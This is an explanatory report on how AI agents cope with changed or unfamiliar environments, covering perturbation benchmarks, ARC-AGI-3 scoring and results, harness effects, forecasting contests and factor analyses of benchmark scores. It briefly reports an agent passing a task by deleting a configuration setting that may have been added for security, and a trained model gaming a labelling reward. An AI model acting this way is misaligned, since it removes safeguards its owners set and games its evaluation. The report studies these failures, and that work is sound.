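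Agents have more trouble recognizing a change when it produces no error message. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered instructions, background information and tool descriptions, and examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the original task but failed the altered one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. Zhu and colleagues compared faults that produced an error with faults that produced a plausible but wrong answer. Even with the general warning, agents' recovery rate was an average of 37 percentage points higher for the faults that produced an error.

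The same problem appears when an agent has learned something that later stops being true. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents have to discover an environment's hidden rules, which can change without notice. The agents often reasoned well from informative evidence but struggled to collect it and to realise that earlier findings were out of date. A tester who uses only changes that trigger error messages will therefore miss this important kind of failure.

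### More reasoning and different training

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before each action. Raising it from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's score on the ET-eval variants from 41.5% to 61.9% and cut its adaptation gap from 44.0 points to 32.6. GPT-OSS-120B improved less, and its gap fell from 52.8 points to 48.9. Kimi-2.6 did best on the variants at the medium setting and had its largest gap at the high setting.

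These results matter for comparing models because the main test did not use the same reasoning setting for all of them. For instance, GPT-5.4-mini ran at high effort and Kimi-2.6 at its default, which is roughly medium. That difference doesn't explain their reversal. With reasoning turned off, Kimi-2.6 solved only 83.0% of the base tasks but still solved 65.5% of the variants, more than GPT-5.4-mini did at high effort. The reversal between GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 is less certain, because GPT-OSS-120B at high effort scored 35.3% on the variants, almost level with Grok-4.20's 35.5%.

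Singh and colleagues also tested whether training could improve adaptation. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, mainly with GRPO, a method that has the model attempt each task several times and then makes its more successful behaviour more likely. They also tried ECHO, which adds training to predict the computer's output. Each training set contained 8,000 tasks. One set had only ordinary tasks, and the others were half novel variants. The table gives the results on ET-eval, which shared no tasks with the training sets.

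| Training of Qwen3-8B | Base tasks | Novel variants | Gap | Variant score as share of base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| Ordinary tasks plus variants of other tasks, GRPO | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| Ordinary tasks plus variants of the same tasks, GRPO | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

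Ordinary training raised scores on both the base task and the changed task but widened the gap between them. Under GRPO, the model's score on the changed task stayed at a fifth of its base score, so the gap widened because the base score rose, not because the model adapted worse. Under ECHO, that share nearly doubled, so ordinary training can improve relative adaptation even as the gap in points grows.

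Training on novel variants had a clearer effect. The score on new variants was 11.1% after ordinary GRPO training and between 27.6% and 29.5% after training on novel variants, with almost no change on base tasks. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, showed the same pattern, and the gap between its base and variant scores fell from 40.7 points to 31.6. The benefit on TB-Lite was small, with the smaller model's score on variants rising from 2.7% to at most 5.0%.

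The researchers then had the smaller model label each command with its purpose before running it: executing a plan, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels raised its score on the ET-eval variants from 29.5% to 37.9% and reduced the gap to 26.4 points. Rewarding the labels directly was less successful. One reward gave credit for trying new fixes after a failure that the model had labelled as a problem to diagnose or revise. The model then used those labels after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but more of its commands failed and its score on the variants dropped to 25.1%.

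AGNI generated both the training variants and the test variants, so the model may have learned to handle the kinds of change that GPT-5.5 tends to produce. The experiment doesn't test how the model would handle changes from other sources.

Larger models might adapt better without special training, but the evidence is limited. Among six open models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary task success but only about five points in the rate of recovery from faults. This is a rough estimate because the models came from different developers and differed in much besides size.

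### How the selection of changes affects the gap

AGNI prompts GPT-5.5 for changes that will lower the scores of weaker or less careful agents, and keeps only those that break the original solution. A drop in scores is therefore almost guaranteed. The differences between models and the effect of disclosure are more informative, because the selection did not fix them in advance.

GPT-5.5 also had several roles that could have affected its result. AGNI discarded every variant that GPT-5.5 could not solve in eight attempts, which helped GPT-5.5 relative to the other six models. But the changes targeted assumptions from GPT-5.5's own runs, which may have hurt it. Nobody can tell from the scores which effect was larger.

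The same model, GPT-5.5, rated how plausibly each variant's condition could arise in practice, and gave 72% of the variants at least four points out of five. If GPT-5.5 is wrong about what happens on real computers, its ratings will reflect that error. The pairs are also not always perfectly matched. In one task, the agent must recover lost edits to a website. The variant changes how the software resolves conflicting edits, but it also simplifies the project's history.

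An agent can adapt successfully in a way the computer's owner would not want. In one task, the agent must repair a program that installs software packages. In the variant, a configuration setting also stops the program from searching the online package index. In one successful run, GPT-OSS-120B found the setting and deleted it. On a real computer, an administrator might have added that setting for security, but the grader would still count deleting it as a success.

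An agent's failure rate in use also depends on how often such changes occur, which the gap does not measure. On ET-eval, agents succeed on average 84.1% of the time in ordinary conditions and 53.4% of the time after a change that breaks their usual strategy. If an agent with these rates meets such a change in one task in 50, its overall success rate is 0.98 × 84.1 + 0.02 × 53.4, or 83.5%. If a software update causes such a change in every task that follows, the rate for those tasks is 53.4%. An owner has to use records of the actual work to find out how often such changes happen.

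How often a change breaks an agent's strategy may also explain why most models coped well with the tool faults and changed data formats in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues. They made tool calls fail at random 20% of the time, but did not select changes that would defeat an agent's strategy. An agent can often recover from a failed call by retrying. If only one change in 20 breaks a strategy, and each one that does lowers the score by 30 points, the average loss is 1.5 points. They also found no systematic relationship between robustness and task difficulty, although most models scored so close to the maximum for these two kinds of change that a relationship would have been hard to detect.

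Xu and colleagues' results fall between these two. They had a language model choose changes that suited each task, without starting from the assumptions of a successful run, and had another model check that the task was still solvable. They tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with 12 altered versions of every task. On average, the models lost 21.8% of their original score on APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and law tasks, and 26.4% on Toolathlon, a set of tasks in ordinary software applications. Newer models also lost points, but some lost much less than average. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% on APEX-Agents and 12.6% on Toolathlon, and Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8% and 11.6%.

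These results support the finding that models with similar scores can react differently to change. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the original APEX-Agents tasks, but when the tasks were changed, Hunyuan-3-High lost 15.5% of its score and Qwen3.8-Max lost 43.1%. More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance with ten models.

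A model that adapts well in one setting may do badly in another. Singh and colleagues tested seven models on ET-eval, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning turned off, lost the smallest share of its base score, 17%. Xu and colleagues tested the same July 2026 version with reasoning at its maximum. Of their ten models, it scored highest on the original APEX-Agents tasks but lost the largest share of its score, 46.6%, when they altered the tasks.

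## Testing on environments and questions nobody has seen

When an agent finds that a folder is read-only, only one of its assumptions is wrong. Its knowledge of what folders are for, what its user wants and how to type a command still applies. The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's work on generalization, use puzzles and games that designers made from scratch, so a system has to work out nearly everything during the test. Forecasting tests cover familiar subjects, but nobody knows the answers when the test takes place.

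### From puzzles to games

The first version, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the system has to infer the transformation and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that need more steps of reasoning. On average, people take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

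Keeping the test puzzles private did not fully protect either version. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the third version, explains that a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The private puzzles then resemble ones the model has practised. The foundation, which runs the tests, believes this happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it wrote the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or its colours. The model's reasoning still treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

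ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 hand-made games, 25 public and 110 private. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) promised "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". A model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

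The games rely on a few basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, so a green square does not mean "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers tried to write one program that solved both. If that program was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar.

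Each game has at least six levels. The first is deliberately easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics. The private games are also new to both developers and models, as Chollet's developer-aware generalization requires.

### Scoring by the number of actions

A system scores well if it needs few actions compared with people who are playing for the first time. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. For each level that the system completes,

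level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the system took. An unfinished level scores zero. The formula printed in the technical report squares the 1.15 as well, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the report's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both set the maximum at 115%.

The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A system that fails to finish the last level of a five-level game therefore loses points on the level that has a third of the total weight.

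| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (reduced from 1.56) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 4.90/15, or 32.7%, although the system completed four of the five levels. The game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 66.7%. The overall score is the average of all the game scores.

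Accounts of the human baseline differ because ARC Prize changed it. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced this with the median player on each level. The technical report specifies the "upper median" of the people who completed the level, which is the third-best player whether four or five people completed it. ARC Prize later called the baseline simply the median, referring to the same measure.

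ARC Prize made the change because the second-best player's result depended partly on luck, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution. The new rules, which also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, increased scores by only about half a percentage point, so they cannot explain the much larger rise that came later.

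Under either definition, the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of about ten people completed it. In its data on the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. The claim that humans score 100% therefore means that every game can be solved by some untrained people, not that a typical person would solve them all.

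momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen a measure that would produce it. The scoring does magnify the gap. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. In a six-level game, a system that completes only the first level, just before that limit, scores 0.04/21, or 0.19%. It could do this in every game and its overall score would be no higher. But the first level is meant to be easy, so such a system would still have failed to learn most of what the games require.

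### How the early models failed

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of four leading models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. To find out why these two models scored so low, ARC Prize wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' moves and reasoning in 160 recorded runs, and checked the findings by hand. It found three common patterns.

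The most frequent failure was that a model identified what an action did but could not turn this into a rule for playing the game. In one game, the player has to rotate a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Within six moves, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key rotated the container and another poured or dipped the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and scored zero. Some agents in Singh and colleagues' tests likewise detected a change without diagnosing it.

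The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban, and used their actions to test rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Knowledge from training hindered the models here, because a slight visual resemblance led them to make many false assumptions.

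In other runs, a model completed a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, acting on the theory that a click teleported its character. The real mechanic involved matching shapes and pushing them, but the first level could be completed despite the mistake. The model kept using the same theory on the second level and never recovered.

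Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept considering others instead of committing to it. The comparison is not exact because GPT-5.5's normal runs did not include its reasoning, so ARC Prize had to use a separate test mode that encouraged the model to explain itself.

### The rise in 2026

Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% by July. In August, Four Signals' *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 30% for Anthropic's newer model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second one, the Provider Adapter. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the latest scores,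 which the foundation released on 4 December.

| Model | Date reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.40% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.20% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
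| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra kept unusually compact notes on the games. In one game with mechanisms of adjustable length, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to the mechanisms with colour numbers 8 and 10. In another, a short note recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models invent shorthand, but it was less precise. The notes show that the model had turned its observations into rules and quantities it could plan with, which earlier models had often failed to do. It is unclear from the notes how much the shorthand itself contributed to the score.

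With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they won. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

A system can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level. In a five-level game, a system with the maximum score on the first four levels can take 19% more actions than the baseline on the last and still reach 100%. The score also excludes the cost of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, about $342 for each of the 55 private games in that test. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

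### The effect of the harness

The two harnesses give the model the same games and possible moves, and neither gives it any hints about the games. They differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. The standard harness carries over only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

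The amount of reasoning affected GPT-6 Astra's score far more with the standard harness than with the adapter, where it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. Turning reasoning off gave 35.2%, about twice the score at the low setting, possibly because a model with no hidden reasoning puts more of its working into the visible notes, which are kept for the next move.

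The 62.7% therefore measures both how well GPT-6 Astra works out unfamiliar games and how well it takes notes. The 99.9% measures the model together with OpenAI's memory software. ARC Prize publishes both because the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter is a better guide for customers who will use the provider's own software. The gap between two models can depend on which is used. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points in the standard harness, but by only 2.5 points when each uses its provider's adapter.

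Other harnesses give the model much more help. The foundation tested one that Duke University researchers had developed on three public games. On a variant of another game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on a further game the score stayed at 0%. The foundation concluded that a harness designed around known games does not reliably work on others, and at first planned to leave harnesses out of its official results.

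Zeng and colleagues had more consistent success on the public games. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. If a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which helped raise the second figure. Public games are also a poor test of adaptation, because anyone can study them before building a harness. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

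GPT-6 Astra also wrote programs when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these runs as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

### Better adaptation or a familiar format

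A model could score well on ARC-AGI-3 because it adapts better to new situations in general, or because its developer has prepared it for this kind of game. One argument for general adaptation is that practice can't reveal the rules of a private game. The player has to discover what each object does, and GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves to do so than people did. The foundation also points to recent mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and argues that they draw on the same abilities as the games: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. This is weaker evidence, since a mathematician who sets out to prove a theorem already knows the goal.

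The case for familiarity is that a developer could train a model on thousands of generated imitations of the public games, which anyone can play. The foundation believes this happened with the puzzles in the earlier versions. Training on the imitations would teach a model that keys tend to move things, that a game has a definite way to win and that each level builds on the last. The private games would then contradict fewer of its assumptions, even though their rules were new.

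In the foundation's own competition, teams build systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3. In a 2025 preview with three hidden games, Tufa Labs won with a score of 12.58%, largely by searching for moves that changed the screen. In 2026, Tufa Labs won again with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. The runner-up was 1.4 points behind, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. These results show that a system designed for the format can score high on private games, but they do not show that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on similar games.

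Practice with the format cannot explain the whole rise. The same model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%, so differences in training did not cause that increase. The increase from under 1% to 62.7% is harder to interpret, because only the developers know what the models were trained on. The best evidence would come from testing the same models on games in a format created after they were trained.

Other kinds of test give reason for caution about how far the skill extends. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, yet it solved most of Singh and colleagues' altered computer tasks. A model can therefore do well when one condition changes in a familiar environment and fail when almost everything is unfamiliar. The reverse may also be possible, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the highest scores in the two harnesses but both fell short in Hong's trial of real work. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra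 faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reported user complaints alongside the perfect score.

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that it is AGI, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation had warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also acknowledges that the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", with fixed goals and deterministic rules, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

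Determinism makes learning easier. If a key rotates an object once, it will do so again under the same conditions, so an agent can learn what the key does from one trial. But an agent doing real work may need several attempts to tell whether an error comes from a permanent setting or a temporary fault.

A player of ARC-AGI-3 also knows from the first move that the game is unfamiliar and needs exploring. In the SAIL-ON trials' terms, the games therefore test reaction to novelty far more than detection of it. A model with a perfect score might still fail to notice a change in a familiar setting.

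The best scores are at or near 100%, so the benchmark can no longer show much difference between leading models that use their providers' software. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### Questions about the future

ARC-AGI-3 depends on keeping its private games secret. Its designers know the games, and each time they test a model on its developer's servers, they run a small risk of leaking them. A forecasting test, like the protein competition that Sculley and colleagues described, avoids this problem because the answers do not exist yet. Organisers publish the questions with rules for deciding the answers, collect each forecaster's probabilities and score them after the events.

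Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between AI bots and professional forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) covers questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but 20 points a year before that.

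Metaculus uses a logarithmic scale for such comparisons. On one question, the professionals' lead is

lead = 100 × ln(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the probability they gave to what actually happened and *q* is the probability the bots gave it. If the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, a lead of 20 points means that the professionals gave it about 61%. A lead of 0.26 points means that they gave it 50.1%.

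Both teams answer the same questions, so a generally hard set does not put either at a disadvantage. An easy set can still make a difference between them hard to detect, because the lead is close to zero whenever both are nearly certain and right. Two close results in a row make it less likely that the bots caught up only because one set was easy. These results are therefore strong evidence that the bots have improved at forecasting, and they are less open to doubts about training data than results on ARC-AGI-3.

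Forecasting tests give weaker evidence about how a system handles novelty. Next month's inflation figure is new, but the type of question is familiar, and a forecaster can often do well by starting from how inflation has changed in the past. Many questions may also depend on the same event, such as a war or a financial crisis, so 100 questions can contain much less information than 100 independent trials. The organisers can ask only about events they have thought of. Before December 2025, few people would have thought to ask how a power cut in San Francisco would affect driverless taxis.

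## Whether one score can stand for difficulty and novelty

A separate novelty score is worth producing only if two conditions hold. First, when a change breaks a system's assumptions, the system must fail more often than the task's difficulty would predict. Second, some systems must lose more performance than others, so that the best system on hard tasks is not always the best on changed ones. If every system lost the same amount, testers could rank them using ordinary tasks alone.

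### A simple model

The odds of success are *P*/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of success, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance, 1 to 73% and 2 to 88%. The simplest item response formula makes the log-odds equal to θ − *D*, a system's ability minus the task's difficulty. Novelty adds two terms:

log-odds of success = θ − *D* − ν*N* − κ*DN*

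*N* is 0 for a base task and 1 for its novel variant. A system's sensitivity to novelty, ν (nu), is how much it loses on a variant of zero difficulty. The interaction, κ (kappa), is the extra loss for each unit of difficulty. κ is positive if a change does more harm on hard tasks, perhaps because the agent has to diagnose the change while keeping track of a complicated job.

Suppose agent A has an ability of 3 and a sensitivity of 2, agent B has an ability of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.5, and κ is 0.5 for both. On a base task with a difficulty of 1, A's log-odds of success are 3 − 1 = 2 and B's are 2 − 1 = 1. On the novel variant, A's log-odds are 3 − 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5 and B's are 2 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The table gives the chances of success at three levels of difficulty.

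| Difficulty | A, base task | B, base task | A, novel variant | B, novel variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 38% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 50% | 12% | 18% |

A is ahead on every base task and behind on every variant. If both agents had a sensitivity of 2, A's log-odds would be 1 higher than the other agent's on every base task and every variant. Testers could then treat a variant as an ordinary task with a higher difficulty, *D* + 2 + 0.5*D*, and use a single scale for both kinds of task.

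The same loss in log-odds can be large or small in percentage points. A loss of 2 takes one system from 98% to 88% and another from 73% to 27%. In Singh and colleagues' results on ET-eval, GPT-5.5 had an adaptation gap of 22.5 points and GPT-OSS-120B had one of 49.2, but in log-odds GPT-5.5 lost slightly more, 2.4 against 2.2. However, small differences in scores near 100% can change log-odds considerably. If GPT-5.5's base score had been 98.5% instead of 97.0%, its loss would have been 3.1.

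The choice between percentages and log-odds does not affect which system ranks higher, because the higher percentage always has the higher log-odds. Rank reversals, such as the one between GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6, are therefore better evidence that systems differ in sensitivity than a comparison of their gaps.

### What an average hides

If a test contained equal numbers of base tasks and variants, all with a difficulty of 1, A would score 63% and B 62%, so the two agents would look nearly identical to a buyer. But if changes affected only one task in 50, A would succeed 87% of the time and B 73%. After a software update that affected every task, A would succeed 38% of the time and B 50%.

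In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) plot a system's success rate at each level of difficulty and point out that two systems with the same average can have different curves. One may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The average therefore cannot predict how either system will perform when the mix of tasks changes. The argument applies equally to novelty, since an average over changed and unchanged tasks also depends on the mix.

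Changing the mix of tests in an index can erase one model's lead over another. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, revised its index twice within a week in September 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Before the revisions, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61. The firm first added new tests and removed a saturated one, which cut the lead to 57 to 55. It then added two more tests, and the models tied at 53. Fable 5.1 was still better at knowledge work and scientific computing, while Astra was better at automating workflows and working in a terminal.

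Epoch AI's index also combines different strengths into one score. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. This example compares subjects rather than difficulty and novelty, but it shows that the model with the higher overall score can be worse at the work a buyer cares about.

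The remedies also differ. B's owner might switch to a stronger model, while A's owner might do better to announce software updates in the instructions or train the agent on changed tasks. A training experiment by Singh and colleagues supports this distinction. They used the same method to train a small model on either ordinary tasks or a mixture that was half novel variants. Both raised its score on base tasks by similar amounts, but the model trained on the mixture scored more than twice as high on new variants as the one trained on ordinary tasks. The remedies overlap, though, since giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason raised its scores on both base tasks and new variants.

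### The case for a single score

A novel variant is often harder as well as unexpected. When Singh and colleagues told the models what had changed, the models recovered only about 72% of the performance gap. A novelty score that includes the other 28% partly measures difficulty. To remove that part, testers need a third set of runs in which the agent is told about the change.

Capabilities also tend to rise together. Factor analysis, which Lynch used on the library questionnaires, can estimate how much of the variation in many scores comes from one underlying quantity. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied factor analysis and a related method, principal component analysis, to 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. Four of these imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, and the others cover areas such as academic knowledge and scientific coding. Complete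 results were available for 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting.

Zhu rescaled the scores on the 12 benchmarks so that each benchmark had a variance of 1, for a total variance of 12. The first component accounted for 9.53 of that total, or 79.4%, and the second for only 0.91, less than random data of the same size could easily produce. By the rule Zhu had chosen beforehand, the benchmarks measured one general factor, and the four work benchmarks did not form a separate one.

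Newer models tend to be better at everything, and release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the leading factor's share of the common variance in a three-factor analysis fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no reduction.

Zhu also tested whether one number is enough to predict AI models' scores on each of the four work benchmarks. A statistical model using only the average score on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variance, and one using three factors derived from the same scores explained 81%. This gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance. With methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the three factors, but these methods were less accurate overall. A single score therefore captures most of what separates these AI models,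 and a few more numbers capture slightly more.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a dominant factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models on ten benchmarks. The paper used data from Artificial Analysis too, so it is not independent confirmation.

The factor may not be stable. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used four older benchmarks and found that the first principal component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length. But the comparison is based on eight earlier models and only four later ones. Krakauer also relied on principal component analysis, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) warns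 that this method treats all variation as shared, including errors from the wording or answer format of one benchmark.

These analyses show that models that are good at one subject tend to be good at others. None compared base tasks with their novel variants, so they do not show whether the same models also cope well with change. Singh and colleagues scored seven models on both, and the correlation between base and variant scores was 0.92 on ET-eval, 0.98 on TB-Lite and 0.97 on TB-2. A model's base score therefore predicts its rank on changed tasks well, except among models with similar base scores, and buyers often choose between such models.

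A novelty score would be more convincing if the same models consistently did better or worse than expected across different sets of changes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is 4 to 12 points above a straight line fitted to Singh and colleagues' results on each of the three test sets. GPT-5.4-mini is 9 points below the line on ET-eval and 13 below on TB-2, but almost exactly on it on TB-Lite. Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost a larger share of its score than any other model in Xu and colleagues' test, which used other kinds of change. Sensitivity to novelty may therefore need more than one score as well.

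Extra scores are also less precise unless testers run more tasks, which costs more. At a success rate near 50%, a score from one attempt at each of 400 unrelated tasks has a 95% margin of about ±5 percentage points. If testers instead use 200 base tasks and 200 unrelated changed tasks, the margin is about ±7 points for each score and ±10 for the gap between them. Measuring the gap as precisely as the single score would take 1,600 tasks. At the $7.63 per task that Claude Fable 5.1 cost on Artificial Analysis's index in September, that would raise the cost from about $3,050 to $12,200.

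Pairing each variant with its own base task reduces the testing needed to measure the difference between their scores, because much of what makes one hard also makes the other hard and cancels out. Still, a developer who only wants to know whether this month's model is better than last month's may reasonably decide that one score is enough.

### A search for surprising tasks in METR's suite

If novelty causes failures that difficulty does not predict, existing results might include tasks on which agents do unexpectedly badly. In 2026, a researcher looked for features of METR's tasks that would explain such results and found almost none.

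The researcher measured surprise as

unexpected difficulty = predicted success rate − actual success rate

where the prediction comes from METR's time-horizon curve. If a model has a 50% chance on a task according to its curve but succeeds in five of six attempts, the result is 50 − 83, or −33 percentage points, so the task was easier than expected. The researcher averaged this figure over two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2, and two from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, 4.5. The study left out METR's shortest tasks, which are usually trivial for recent models.

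GPT-5.4 worked inside each task's environment, with the tools an agent would have, and judged whether the task had each of about 25 features. One was closeness to the training data, meaning that the task probably belonged to the same broad class as tasks used to train leading models. Another was whether an agent could succeed without any novel idea. Others were whether the agent could easily check its own score, whether it could recover from mistakes, and whether a team of people could finish the task in under a tenth of the time one person would need.

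The researcher compared each feature with unexpected difficulty in three ways: their correlation, the difference in average unexpected difficulty between tasks with and without the feature, and how often the feature correctly predicted whether a task would be easier or harder than expected. Before running the full analysis, the researcher named the three most promising features. One applied to tasks where progress was easy to check and no new ideas were needed. Another applied to tasks where an agent could improve its solution step by step with known approaches, and to tasks too straightforward to need that.

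All three had small effects, and one was in the wrong direction. In a wider set of features, only one had a statistically significant link in the expected direction. Tasks that an agent could solve by combining known approaches were easier than expected, but this result was barely significant, and on only one of the three measures.

The researcher still believes that agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, and blames the lack of signal mainly on the method and the data. METR's suite consists of software tasks that a program can grade, so it leaves out many kinds of task where a pattern might appear. Some features were vaguely defined, and yes-or-no ratings can't capture differences of degree. The researcher checked a few of GPT-5.4's ratings, which seemed reasonable, but did not always understand the tasks well enough to be sure.

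The measure of surprise may also be noisy. It depends on imperfect human completion times and on the assumption that METR's curve has the right shape. A model that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have solved honestly. Some tasks use websites that have changed since people were timed on them. Several correlated causes may also act together, in which case testing one feature at a time could miss them all.

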